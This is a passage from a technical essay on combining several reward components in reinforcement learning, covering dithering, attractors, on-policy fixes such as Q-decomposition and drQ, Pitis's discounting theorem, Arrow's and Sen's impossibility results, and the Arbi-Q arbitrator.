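The left side uses the best next action for each component separately, while the right side uses one action for all of them. The two sides are equal only when a single action is best for every component. Humphrys noted that choosing the action with the largest sum of such values is also correct when the discount factor is zero, because later steps then don't affect the values.

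The overestimate can change the choice only because it differs between actions. In the example it is 11 for $y$ and zero for $x$ and $z$, so it favours $y$, the action that puts off the disagreement.

### Dithering

Humphrys described the consequences in 1997, using a symbolic argument that can be illustrated with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of 1. Suppose one component will receive its reward if the system takes a certain action now. The component scores that action at 1. It scores the alternative at 0.9, which assumes that the system will take the rewarded action one step later. The component's estimated loss from the alternative is therefore only 0.1.

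Two other components assign a higher value to the alternative. Each would need this step and five more to reach its goal, so the alternative is worth $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. If the system chooses the other action now, the predicted reward comes one step later and is worth $0.9^6$, or about 0.53. For each component, the alternative is therefore worth about 0.059 more.

| | Near goal first | Head for the distant goals |
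|---|---|---|
| Near component | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| First distant component | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Second distant component | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| **Total** | **2.06** | **2.08** |

The distant components together gain about 0.118, which is more than the near component's loss of 0.1. But the total of 2.08 relies on the system both turning back to the near goal at the next step and continuing without interruption towards the distant ones, which is impossible.

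The near component may never collect its reward, because the others can outvote it at every later step. The same can happen to the distant components. If their goals later require different directions, each may come within a step of its goal and be outvoted by others that are still far from theirs. Humphrys called this dithering. In the worst case, the system always takes the action with the highest total value and never earns any reward.

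He considered having each component learn values that reflect how often its preferred action will actually be taken, but was reluctant because each component's values would then depend on all the others. He preferred to keep the components off-policy and change the arbitrator, using his rule of minimising the largest individual loss. That rule compares losses of 0.1 and 0.059, and so selects the near component's action. A component's potential loss also grows as its goal gets closer, so the system tends to keep pursuing a goal until it is reached.

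This works in the example, but the result depends on the scales. If one of the distant goals were worth 2 instead of 1, its component's loss would be 0.118, and that component would interrupt the near one. The rule makes dithering less likely but doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

### Attractors

A system can also get stuck with only two components. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, consider a state with three actions. The first achieves the first component's goal, gives a reward of $r_1$ and ends the task. The second does the same for the second component's goal, with a reward of $r_2$. The third leaves the system in the same state.

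Each off-policy component scores doing nothing as a delay of one step before it gets its own reward. The total for doing nothing is therefore $\gamma r_1 + \gamma r_2$, although the system can never collect both rewards. Doing nothing beats either goal when

$$\gamma > \frac{r_1}{r_1+r_2} \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma > \frac{r_2}{r_1+r_2}.$$

The system then faces the same choice with the same scores at the next step, so it waits forever. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor.

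With two equal rewards, any discount factor above one half creates the trap. At 0.9, the system escapes only if one reward is at least nine times the other. Long-term planning requires a high discount factor, but the higher the factor, the less a delay reduces a reward's estimated value. Adding components lowers the threshold for the trap. With ten equal goals, only one of which the system can achieve, a factor just above 0.1 is enough to create it.

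The case resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good options, except that here doing nothing has the highest score. Laroche and colleagues point out that adding randomness won't help. The system may also wander forever among similar states without achieving anything, which is harder to spot in a log than standing still.

They prove that attractors can't occur if, for every component, no action is worse than losing one turn. Scheduling can meet this condition when each component covers one task and work on another task merely delays it. Navigation can't, because a step towards one goal may be a step away from another. A task that can end with some goals unmet doesn't meet it either. The condition guarantees progress but not the best total, so even without attractors the system may choose badly, as it did at the start of this section.

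### Learning the values of the arbitrator's choices

Russell and Zimdars proposed on-policy learning as the remedy in 2003. In their design, Q-decomposition, each component learns from its own reward function and the arbitrator applies the summing rule. They showed that if every component learns by Sarsa, the system reaches a globally optimal policy, one that earns the largest possible total of all the components' rewards. If the components learn by Q-learning, the system's behaviour is globally suboptimal. They illustrated these results in two domains that required the agent to coordinate several behaviours. Sprague and Ballard published an equivalent method, GM-Sarsa, in the same year.

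The arbitrator needs the components' values, not just their recommendations. If the three stakeholders' components output only their top-rated actions, the arbitrator would receive one vote each for $x$, $y$ and $z$, and no information about how each component rates the other two actions.

The result doesn't determine how to weight the components, because "globally optimal" means optimal for whatever total the builder has defined. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a method that still sums the components but first transforms the tasks so that a higher-priority task always takes precedence, however large the rewards for the others.

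Russell and Zimdars called the error in off-policy components the illusion of control. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) demonstrates it with an agent that divides its confidence among several moral theories, each with its own component. In a version of the trolley problem, the agent can lie to a guard and can push a large man to his death to save others. With Q-learning components, the agent often lied and then didn't push. The component for a theory that favours pushing gives the lie a high score because the score is calculated as if that theory will also determine the next action, but a different theory may determine it. With components trained by a form of Sarsa, the agent never lied without pushing.

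The components can also avoid the illusion by evaluating another shared policy. Laroche and colleagues had each component score actions as if the system would choose all its later actions at random. In the three-stakeholder example, $y$ would then score 2 for A, 2.33 for B and 1.67 for C, or 6 in total, and the arbitrator would choose $z$. These scores are consistent and can't create attractors, but they are a poor guide to what a competent system could achieve over many steps, because they measure how well a random one would do.

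The same distinction applies to value models that guide a language model as it writes, as in the MAVIS system. The value of an unfinished answer depends on which policy will write the rest. If all the value models estimate the value of letting the original model finish the answer, their sum is a consistent forecast of the original model's behaviour, not the guided system's.

### The hybrid reward architecture and its repair

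Some later methods did not use on-policy learning. The hybrid reward architecture, which van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a component for each part of the reward by Q-learning and adds the results. It did well in two domains. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also acknowledges that separately learned values don't add up to the optimum, but treats their sum as a rough approximation that takes little computation.

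In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) object that this architecture generally overestimates the true values, and that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad no matter how long training lasts. They also needed accurate components because they wanted to use them to explain a system's decisions. An explanation such as "this action is better for safety but worse for fuel" is misleading if the scores describe actions the system will never take.

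In one of their tests, an agent moves around a grid containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. Taking the treasure, which is worth 15, ends the episode. The hybrid agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, then repeatedly moved right into a wall until time ran out. Its gold component's estimate for moving into the wall included gold the agent could still collect afterwards, whereas taking the treasure would end the episode and rule that out. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step lowered the treasure component's estimate by only 0.15. The summed value of moving into the wall therefore included both rewards, so the agent kept doing it and received neither.

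Sarsa avoids this problem, but its values include the effects of the random actions a system has to try while learning. The system normally stops taking random actions after training, so the values describe a slightly worse policy than the one in use. Taking fewer random actions during training doesn't fully fix this mismatch, because the components also need experience of the actions the arbitrator rejects.

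Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore used a third rule, which they call drQ. It first finds the arbitrator's preferred next action,

$$a^{+} = \arg\max_b \sum_j Q_j(s',b),$$

and then moves every component's estimate towards $r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^{+})$. Researchers call this rule off-policy too, because it can learn about the arbitrator's preferred actions while the system is trying others. It doesn't suffer from the illusion of control, though, since no component assumes that it will choose the next action alone.

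When the program stores a separate value for every state and action, drQ provably converges to an optimal policy for the total reward, and each component converges to its correct value under that policy. The usual conditions for Q-learning apply, including that the system keeps trying every action in every state. Convergence is harder to prove for the separate components than for the total because the arbitrator's preferred actions keep changing early in learning, which leaves the components with no fixed policy to evaluate.

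In the grid test, neural-network versions of drQ and Sarsa both learned the optimal policy, and their component values were almost exactly right. The hybrid agent's values stayed far from the true ones. The second test was to land a simulated spacecraft, with eight kinds of reward. Sarsa and drQ learned to land safely, while the hybrid agent got steadily worse.

These are small simulated worlds, so they show how the error arises but not how large it is in a present-day system. A builder can measure its size by recording each component's score for the chosen action in a sample of decisions, then comparing that score with the sum of discounted rewards the component receives afterwards. If most components receive much less than their scores predicted, the scores may be based on more control than the components have.

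### What the repair costs

An off-policy component depends only on the environment and its own stakeholder's rewards, while an on-policy component also depends on the arbitrator's choices, and therefore on all the other components and their weights.

Suppose C's reward from $r$ at the second choice rises from 5 to 8. The arbitrator now takes $r$ instead of $q$, and B's correct value for $y$ falls from 7 to 0, although nothing about B has changed. An auditor who tested B's component alone could not tell whether 7 or 0 was right. One gamed component can therefore also change what the others learn.

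Changing the weights has a similar effect. If the builder doubles A's weight, $p$ wins the second choice, so A's value for $y$ rises from 0 to 6 and B's falls from 7 to 0. The components must then relearn their values, so on-policy learning removes much of the convenience of keeping them separate.

Components are also harder to keep small. In Simpkins and Isbell's simulation, the rabbit's food component tracks only the rabbit and the food. But if the arbitrator turns away from food whenever the wolf is near, the component can't predict that turn without knowing where the wolf is. Russell and Zimdars found that components can use much smaller sets of states and actions in some cases, but not all.

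Laroche and colleagues explain that if every component observes the full state, updating all of them with the arbitrator's best next action is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning on the weighted total reward. If the components observe only parts of the state, they aren't guaranteed to converge, because the arbitrator's behaviour depends on information they lack. Off-policy components are guaranteed to converge if each one's part of the state is enough to predict what happens to it, but the sum of their values may be wrong.

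Their experiment used a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player collects fruit in a maze with 76 positions. Despite the missing guarantee, components that learned from the arbitrator's next action scored about as well as off-policy ones and tolerated noise that made the off-policy ones very unstable.

For a system that serves people, correct forecasts usually matter more than this drawback, since a score calculated as if the other stakeholders will give way is of no use to a stakeholder. Off-policy components are easier to defend when the task ends after one action, or when the same next action is nearly always best under every component.

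### When stakeholders discount the future differently

Everything so far assumes that the components share a discount factor. If they don't, even perfectly accurate forecasts can lead a system to the behavior that scores lowest on its own total.

Pitis gives an example with two objectives, work and play. Playing for a day is worth 0.5 to the play objective, whose discount factor is 0.5. Working for a day is worth 0.3 to the work objective, whose discount factor is 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted values of each plan:

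| Plan | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Play every day | $0.5 / (1-0.5)$ | 1.00 |
| Work every day | $0.3 / (1-0.9)$ | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | $0.5 + 0.9 \times 3$ | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | $0.75 + 0.81 \times 3$ | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it decides to play again. It postpones work forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

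On-policy learning doesn't help here. Suppose the system works every day and its components have learned this correctly. Playing today and then going back to work scores 3.20, compared with 3.00 for continuing to work, so the arbitrator switches to play. Once the system plays every day, working for one day and then returning to play scores 0.80, compared with 1.00 for continuing to play, so it keeps playing. The components now correctly predict the total of 1.00 that the system gets.

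Pitis proves that no way of combining the values avoids such conflicts in general. His theorem asks for a group ranking that meets these conditions:

- **Expected utility.** Each party and the group obey the axioms used in Harsanyi's theorem.
- **Dynamic consistency.** What a party or the group prefers today for tomorrow's actions is what it will prefer when tomorrow comes.
- **Pareto indifference.** If every party is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
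- **Unrestricted domain.** The method works for any combination of preferences that individually meet the first two conditions, including those with different discount factors.
- **Sensitivity.** Each party's preferences can make a difference to the group's ranking.

If there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no group ranking meets all five.

The core of the proof compares two plans that start with the same action and differ only afterwards. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the first plan's advantage over the second for parties 1 and 2, as each will value it tomorrow. Valued today, these advantages are $\gamma_1 D_1$ and $\gamma_2 D_2$. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is a weighted sum of the parties' values, so the first plan's advantage for the group today is $w_1\gamma_1 D_1 + w_2\gamma_2 D_2$.

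Dynamic consistency gives a second expression for the same quantity. The group's advantage tomorrow is $w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2$, and today the group multiplies this by its own discount factor, $\gamma_G$. Therefore

$$w_1\gamma_1 D_1 + w_2\gamma_2 D_2 = \gamma_G\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2).$$

This has to hold whatever the two advantages are, so it requires $\gamma_1 = \gamma_G$ when $D_2$ is zero and $\gamma_2 = \gamma_G$ when $D_1$ is zero. The parties must therefore share a discount factor, which contradicts the assumption that their factors can differ. Pitis argues that for practical purposes the result also covers systems that choose at random with probabilities based on the total, as language models do.

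The proof keeps the weights fixed over time, and his remedy is to let them change. After each step, the system multiplies party $i$'s weight by $\gamma_i/\gamma_G$. It has to store only one extra number for each objective, the product of these factors so far, whereas storing the full history of states and actions would soon become impractical.

In the example, both weights start at 1. With $\gamma_G$ set to 1 for illustration, they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work on the second day. Starting work is then worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$ and postponing it again is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.7 = 2.68$, so the agent starts work as planned.

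In a group of people, the remedy has the less welcome effect of reducing impatient members' influence over time. Suppose A, B and C face their original choice at every step, and the original table gives their immediate payoffs. A's discount factor is 0.5, while B and C have 0.9. A's weight relative to theirs falls to 0.56 at the second step and 0.31 at the third. The arbitrator chooses $y$ only while A's relative weight is above one third, so it switches to $z$ at the third step and never switches back. A receives 6 at each of the first two steps and nothing after that.

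This plan was the best by everyone's values at the first step, but A may well object at the third, since A cares as much about the present then as at the start. Pitis acknowledges that a group that sticks to its plans in this way is bound forever by its first set of preferences. He also leaves open how to set the group's own discount factor, and warns against accepting an answer merely because it seems to work.

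He suggests two compromises. The system could commit to a plan for a fixed number of steps and then reset the weights. Or it could let the influence of past weights fade by mixing in a little of each party's original weight at every step. He tests the second idea on a version of the work-and-play example in which the agent gradually comes to prefer occasional play. With no influence from the past, the agent plays for the first five days, and its plan is worth 2.635 by its first-day values. If the past keeps 90 per cent of its influence at each step, the agent plays once and then works for 14 days, and its plan is worth 3.105. With full influence, it plays once and then works for ever, and its plan is worth 3.200. In the first two cases, the agent eventually settles into playing every ten days, the schedule it has come to prefer.

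The simplest alternative is to give every component the same discount factor, which removes the conflict. That is reasonable for a robot's subgoals, since the builder decides how patient they should be. For people, it means overriding how they weigh the present against the future, and Pitis leaves open whether any single discount factor could be right for everybody.

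## Which guarantees cannot be had together

Like several other results, Pitis's theorem proves that no rule can meet all of a few conditions that each look reasonable on their own. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best known of these results in 1950. His theorem concerns rankings, but an extension of it covers numerical scores and limits what a builder can expect from any arbitrator.

### Arrow's theorem

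Suppose that a finite number of parties each rank the same actions, and that there are at least three actions. Arrow wanted a social welfare function that uses only these rankings and meets four conditions:

- **Universality.** The function gives a complete and transitive overall ranking for every combination of rankings the parties might have.
- **Unanimity.** If every party ranks one action above another, so does the overall ranking.
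- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall ranking of two actions depends only on how each party ranks those two.
- **No dictator.** No party's preference between two actions always prevails, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no function meets all four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* calls this startling, because the conditions require only some respect for the parties' wishes and some consistency in the result.

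Majority voting illustrates the difficulty. Keep A and B as they are in the three-stakeholder example, but let C value $x$, $y$ and $z$ at 3, 2 and 10. The rankings are now:

| Party | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
| B | $y$ | $z$ | $x$ |
| C | $z$ | $x$ | $y$ |

A and C put $x$ above $y$, A and B put $y$ above $z$, and B and C put $z$ above $x$. These majorities form a cycle, so majority voting gives no overall ranking and fails universality.

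A short proof uses the same three rankings in its main step. A group is decisive if the overall ranking puts one action above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. Unanimity makes the group of all parties decisive. The main step shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Some single party must therefore be decisive, which makes that party a dictator.

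The first step is to show that a group with power over one pair of actions has power over every pair. Suppose a group gets its way on $x$ over $y$ when everyone else prefers $y$. Let the group rank $x$ above $y$ above $z$, and let everyone else rank $y$ above both $x$ and $z$. The overall ranking puts $x$ above $y$ because the group gets its way, and $y$ above $z$ because everyone agrees, so it must put $x$ above $z$. Everyone else may rank $x$ and $z$ either way, and by independence only the parties' rankings of $x$ and $z$ matter. The group therefore gets its way on $x$ over $z$ whatever everyone else prefers. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

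Suppose that A and B together are decisive, and take the rankings in the table. Both put $y$ above $z$, so the overall ranking does too. If the overall ranking also puts $x$ above $z$, then A alone is decisive, because only A ranks them that way. Otherwise it puts $z$ level with or above $x$, and therefore $y$ above $x$. Only B ranks $y$ above $x$, so B alone is decisive. The argument also works if A, B and C are groups of any size, even if C is empty, so one can keep splitting a decisive group until a single decisive party remains.

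### Why the raw sum escapes

Arrow's theorem covers functions that use only rankings, so it doesn't apply directly to the summing rule, which also depends on the size of the scores.

Arrow's conditions can be restated for scores, so that independence means the overall ranking of two actions depends only on the parties' scores for those two. The raw sum then meets all four conditions. It gives a ranking for any scores, including those for which majority voting failed to give one, where the totals are 13, 15 and 14. An action that everyone scores higher has a higher total. In the original example, $y$'s total exceeds $z$'s by 4 (6 from A, plus 3 from B, minus 5 from C), whatever the scores for $x$. No party always decides the ranking, because the others can outweigh it if their scores differ enough.

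The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as proof that populist democracy is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen and others concluded instead that rankings carry too little information for a satisfactory social choice. The raw sum escapes the theorem, which supports Sen's reading.

But Sen also proved that numbers don't help by themselves. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) he considered rules that use numerical utilities but must give the same ranking when each party's numbers change by that party's own multiplier and constant:

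$$U_i \;\to\; a_i + b_i\,U_i, \qquad b_i > 0.$$

A builder might want such a rule when different programmers wrote the components and never agreed on a unit. Sen showed that adding this requirement to Arrow's other conditions again leaves only a dictatorship.

The scores for $y$ and $z$ show why. A scores them 6 and 0, and dividing by 6 gives 1 and 0. B scores them 7 and 4, and subtracting 4 and dividing by 3 also gives 1 and 0. C scores them 5 and 10, and subtracting 5 and dividing by 5 gives 0 and 1. The rule has to treat the rescaled scores as equivalent to the originals, but they show only that A and B rank $y$ higher and C ranks $z$ higher. The same reduction works for any pair of actions. A rule that compares one pair at a time can therefore use only rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

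Under any change of scale, the gap between A's scores for $y$ and $z$ also remains 60 per cent of the gap between its scores for $x$ and $z$. But a comparison of $y$ with $z$ that used this ratio would depend on A's score for $x$, which independence does not allow. Range normalisation violates independence because it uses ratios of this kind.

### What has to be comparable

Several cases lie between a fully common scale and completely separate ones. Kevin Roberts worked through them in *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (1980). He kept versions of universality, unanimity and independence, added a mild continuity requirement, and asked which rules remain when the ranking must stay the same under different changes of scale. The table gives the main cases, some of which other economists of the period also worked out.

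| Changes that must not affect the ranking | What one can compare between parties | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A separate multiplier and constant for each party | Nothing | Dictatorship |
| One multiplier for everyone, separate constants | Gains and losses | Weighted sums |
| The same increasing transformation for everyone | Levels, meaning who is better off | If the rule treats parties alike, rules that follow the party at a fixed rank, such as the worst-off |
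| One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Both gains and levels | Sums, the largest minimum, and mixtures such as the average minus a penalty for inequality |
| Separate multipliers, no constants, all scores positive | Percentage gains | Weighted Nash products |

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977) that comparable gains lead to the plain sum if the rule also treats all parties alike. To see why with two parties, suppose a rule prefers giving them 5 each to giving the first 10 and the second 0. Adding a separate constant to each party's scores must not change the ranking, so we can subtract 5 from all of the first party's scores and add 5 to all of the second's. The equal split becomes 0 and 10, and the unequal one becomes 5 and 5, so the rule must prefer 0 and 10 to 5 and 5. Since it treats the parties alike,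 it must also prefer 10 and 0 to 5 and 5, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that the rule prefers the unequal split leads to a contradiction in the same way.

The rule must therefore rank the two actions equally, as it must any two actions with equal totals. Unanimity then requires it to rank actions with larger totals higher. This argument derives the sum without Harsanyi's lotteries. It also explains why the sum does not account for inequality, since there is no way to tell which party has less when each party's zero point can be shifted independently.

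A builder therefore needs to know what the training data makes comparable. For components that learn from comparisons, the usual statistical model, Bradley–Terry, assumes that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(a)-Q(b))}}.$$

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Data of this kind therefore can't determine a component's zero, and any rule that depends on the zero needs another source for it.

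The sum also needs comparable units, and comparisons provide them only if people who care equally answer with equal consistency. In this model, a person who answers more consistently gets larger gaps between options. Someone who picks $y$ over $z$ 73 per cent of the time gets a gap of 1 between them, while someone who picks $y$ 88 per cent of the time gets a gap of 2. If B and C care equally but B answers more carefully, B's component will have larger gaps and more influence on the sum.

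### Five rules compared

The three-stakeholder example allows a direct comparison of five rules: the raw sum, the range-normalised sum, the Borda count, the largest minimum (the egalitarian rule) and the Nash product (the Nash rule). In the Borda count, each party gives two points to its favourite of the three actions, one to the next and none to the last.

| Rule | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
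| Raw sum | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| Range-normalised sum | 1.00 | 1.975 | 1.571 |
| Borda count | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Largest minimum | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Nash product | 0 | 210 | 0 |

All five choose $y$, but they meet different conditions. None has a dictator, and all respect unanimity, though the Nash product does so only when no score is negative.

| Rule | Accepts any scores | Independence | Survives separate multipliers | Survives separate constants | What it needs |
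|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Comparable units |
| Range-normalised sum | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | An agreed list of actions |
| Borda count | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Rankings and an agreed list of actions |
| Largest minimum | Yes | Yes | No | No | Comparable levels |
| Nash product | No | Yes | Yes | No | A meaningful zero and no negative scores |

The table shows how the rules' choices differ after four changes to the example. The first multiplies A's scores by ten. The second adds 10 to all of A's and B's scores. The third adds the action $w$ from the discussion of range scaling, which A scores at −30, B at 0 and C at 2. The fourth adds two inferior copies of $z$. A, B and C score one copy at −1, 3 and 9, and the other at −2, 2 and 8.

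| Rule | A's scores × 10 | A's and B's scores + 10 | Add $w$ | Add two worse copies of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | $x$ | $y$ | $y$ | $y$ |
| Range-normalised sum | $y$ | $y$ | $z$ | $y$ |
| Borda count | $y$ | $y$ | $y$ | $z$ |
| Largest minimum | $y$ | $z$ | $y$ | $y$ |
| Nash product | $y$ | $z$ | $y$ | $y$ |

Every rule changes its choice once. The Borda count does so because of actions that nobody would want, since everyone prefers $z$ to either copy. A and B rank the copies below $z$, which leaves the gap between $y$ and $z$ unchanged. But C ranks them between $z$ and $y$, which widens the gap on C's list from one point to three. The totals become 9 for $z$ and 8 for $y$. Whoever draws up the list of actions could deliberately add such copies to change the choice.

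The largest-minimum rule changes its choice when A and B gain 10 points because C then appears to be the worst-off party under $x$ and $y$. The minimums for $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 2, 5 and 10, so the rule picks $z$. If C's programmer multiplied C's scores by ten, the minimums would be 10, 16 and 10, and the rule would go back to $y$. The rule makes sense only if 5 points leaves C worse off than 6 points leaves A, which is a stronger assumption than that their gains are comparable.

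The same change makes the Nash product 400 for $x$, 1,360 for $y$ and 1,400 for $z$. The rule comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, which measures each party's gain from what it would get if negotiations failed. Suppose that doing nothing would leave A and B at −10 and C at 0. The enlarged scores are then the parties' gains over doing nothing, and someone who accepts Nash's approach should choose $z$. If doing nothing would leave everyone at 0, they should choose $y$. A builder who uses this rule has to choose the fallback outcome from which gains are measured, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of weights.

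Negative scores are a worse problem, because two of them multiply to a positive number. An action worth −20 to A, −20 to B and 10 to C has a product of 4,000, far higher than that of $y$. An arbitrator that uses the Nash product must therefore exclude any action that leaves a party below its zero, and there may be states where this rules out every action.

Humphrys's rule of minimising the largest individual loss resembles the largest-minimum rule but needs different information. It measures each party's loss relative to that party's highest-valued action, so adding a constant to all of a party's values doesn't affect the choice. But the highest-valued action can change with the list of actions. Suppose we add an action worth 20 to A and −20 to both B and C. The rule doesn't choose this action, but it is now A's highest-valued one, so A's losses from $x$, $y$ and $z$ rise to 10, 14 and 20,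 and the rule switches from $y$ to $x$.

Universality is sometimes the easiest guarantee to give up. If the actions lie along a line, such as slower to faster driving speeds, and each party likes an action less the further it is from that party's favourite, majorities can't form a circle. The parties in the original example fit this pattern, with the actions in the order $x$, $y$, $z$, so majority voting ranks $y$ above $z$ above $x$ without using any scores. A builder who relies on this pattern should check that it holds in every state, because changing C's ranking alone was enough to produce the circle above.

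### The result for modular agents

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) brought these theorems into reinforcement learning in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*. They argued that designers usually treat an agent's modules as if they all served one goal, although in real problems their goals may conflict. When they do, the arbitrator's task is a problem of social choice.

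Simpkins and Isbell restate the result that, with three or more actions, no arbitrator can satisfy universality, unanimity, independence, scale invariance and the absence of a dictator all at once. They consider scale invariance the crucial condition because it would let programmers combine separately written modules.

The restated theorem describes scale invariance only as the freedom to multiply a module's scores. Sen's original theorem uses a stronger condition, which also allows a different constant to be added to each module's scores. If all scores are positive, multiplying each module's scores by a different positive number doesn't change how the Nash product ranks the options, and the Nash product also meets the remaining conditions. A builder whose components share a meaningful zero can therefore use it, although the restated theorem appears to exclude it.

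In practice, the zero point of a component's values is often arbitrary. A programmer can reward a component for each step the agent survives, or only penalise it when the agent dies. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.9, an extra reward of 0.1 at every step adds 1 to every action value, which shifts the zero point without changing the component's preferences.

Simpkins and Isbell also write that independence stops a module from affecting the choice by reporting its preferences dishonestly, which could mislead an auditor. The raw sum satisfies independence, yet C can still gain by claiming that $z$ is worth 15. Independence only limits which scores may affect the comparison of two actions, so a module can still misreport those scores. Independence does block one kind of manipulation, in which a module moves a third action up or down its list to change the order of two others,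 as it could under the Borda count. Protection against misreporting in general is a separate condition with its own impossibility result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Bhat and colleagues proposed treating arbitration as a scheduling problem and stating the trade-offs between goals explicitly. According to Simpkins and Isbell, Bhat and colleagues argued for a "benevolent dictator", a special module that would choose the action, but didn't specify how it should work.

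### An arbitrator that learns which module to obey

Simpkins and Isbell supplied the missing method, Arbi-Q, in 2019. Its arbitrator is a reinforcement learner that picks a module in each state, and the agent takes that module's preferred action. The arbitrator learns from a separate reward that represents the agent's overall goal. It never uses the modules' scores directly, so multiplying them has no effect on it.

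They tested this in the world with the rabbit, the food and the wolf. The agent's performance score was 1 for each step in which the rabbit found food, 0.5 for each step in which it avoided the wolf without eating, and 0 for meeting the wolf. They compared Arbi-Q with an agent that summed the scores of modules trained by Sarsa, first with similar reward scales and then with the wolf module's reward multiplied by ten. After the change, the summing agent settled at a significantly lower performance score. Arbi-Q performed similarly to the summing agent before the change, and the change didn't lower Arbi-Q's performance.

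Since the summing agent's modules learned on-policy, the illusion of control can't explain its decline. The rewards themselves can:

| What happens in the step | Food module | Wolf module | Sum | Sum with wolf × 10 | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds food | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Meets the wolf | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −10.1 | 0 |

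With the original rewards, finding food adds 1.1 to the sum compared with an uneventful step, and meeting the wolf subtracts 1.1. The same events add or subtract 0.5 in the performance score, so the summing agent was already pursuing a rescaled version of that score. After the multiplication, avoiding one meeting with the wolf was worth as much as ten meals to the agent, but the two still counted equally in the performance score, so the agent scored lower.

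Arbi-Q's own reward was the performance score, so it had the right trade-off from the start, and no change to the modules could alter that trade-off. The experiment shows convincingly that a summing agent depends on its modules' units. It is weaker evidence that Arbi-Q arbitrates better, because only Arbi-Q trained directly on the measure that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge both agents.

Gupta and colleagues later tested Arbi-Q on a racetrack, on their own version of the rabbit's world and on the Atari game Qbert. The modules' scales again did not affect it, but it learned slowly and ended up with worse policies than their own method did, even when the modules' scales were comparable. Gupta's group also noticed that the 2019 graphs used different horizontal scales for the two agents, and that Arbi-Q had needed orders of magnitude more training.

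They attribute Arbi-Q's poor results to giving one module full control. In their version the predator is almost always close behind, so giving the food module control risks death, and giving the predator module control means ignoring the food. The predator module scores all moves that avoid immediate death equally. An agent that sums scores can use the food module's scores to choose among those moves, but Arbi-Q can't combine the two modules' scores.

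Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that the best action may be one that no module proposes. In the three-stakeholder example, if B's score for $z$ were 7.5 instead of 4, the totals would be 12 for $x$, 18 for $y$ and 17.5 for $z$. The compromise $y$ would still have the highest total, but it would no longer be anyone's favourite, so Arbi-Q could choose only $x$ or $z$.

### Does Arbi-Q escape the theorem?

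Simpkins and Isbell say that Arbi-Q relaxes the ban on dictators, if one regards the arbitrator as a special module, and that by Arrow's theorem the other properties will still hold. Arrow's theorem doesn't support the second claim. Under the theorem, a rule with the other properties must have a dictator, but a rule with a dictator can still lack some of those properties.

Once training has finished, Arbi-Q has most of these properties within a single state. The chosen module's ranking is the overall ranking, so unanimity, independence and scale invariance hold, but that module is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Another module may be chosen in the next state, so the same module need not decide every state. That does little to help a stakeholder whose component never controls the states that matter most to it.

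Independence fails when the arbitrator's training is included. Suppose the arbitrator's reward ranks $x$ above $z$ above $y$. The arbitrator learns to follow A's module, which chooses $x$. Now add an action that A prefers to $x$ but that the arbitrator's reward ranks last. A's module will propose the new action every time, so the arbitrator learns to follow C's module instead, and the system takes $z$. The action $x$ is still available, and the stakeholders and the arbitrator's reward still rank $x$ and $z$ in the same order as before. But the arbitrator can no longer select $x$, because it can't get a second choice from A's module.

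The arbitrator's reward now contains the comparison between goals. Someone decided that a meal is worth 0.5 more than an uneventful step and that meeting the wolf lowers the reward by 0.5, and those numbers set how the goals trade off, as weights would in a sum. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) builds the same requirement into AFABL, a language for programming agents in which an agent has a reward of its own as well as its modules. Simpkins and Isbell admit that it isn't obvious how to write such a reward, and suggest thinking of it as the greater good or as the score in a video game.

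This is an advantage for a robot or a game, where one person can write the overall goal and the modules can be reused without adjustment. With two modules and four actions, the arbitrator's table of values also has half as many entries as that of a single learner covering every state. But as with Gupta and colleagues' global reward, a builder serving A, B and C would still have to compare their interests to write the overall reward. It may be easier to hold someone responsible for a written reward than for an accidental difference in units, but the theorem still applies to whoever writes it.

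### The same choice in training data and current models

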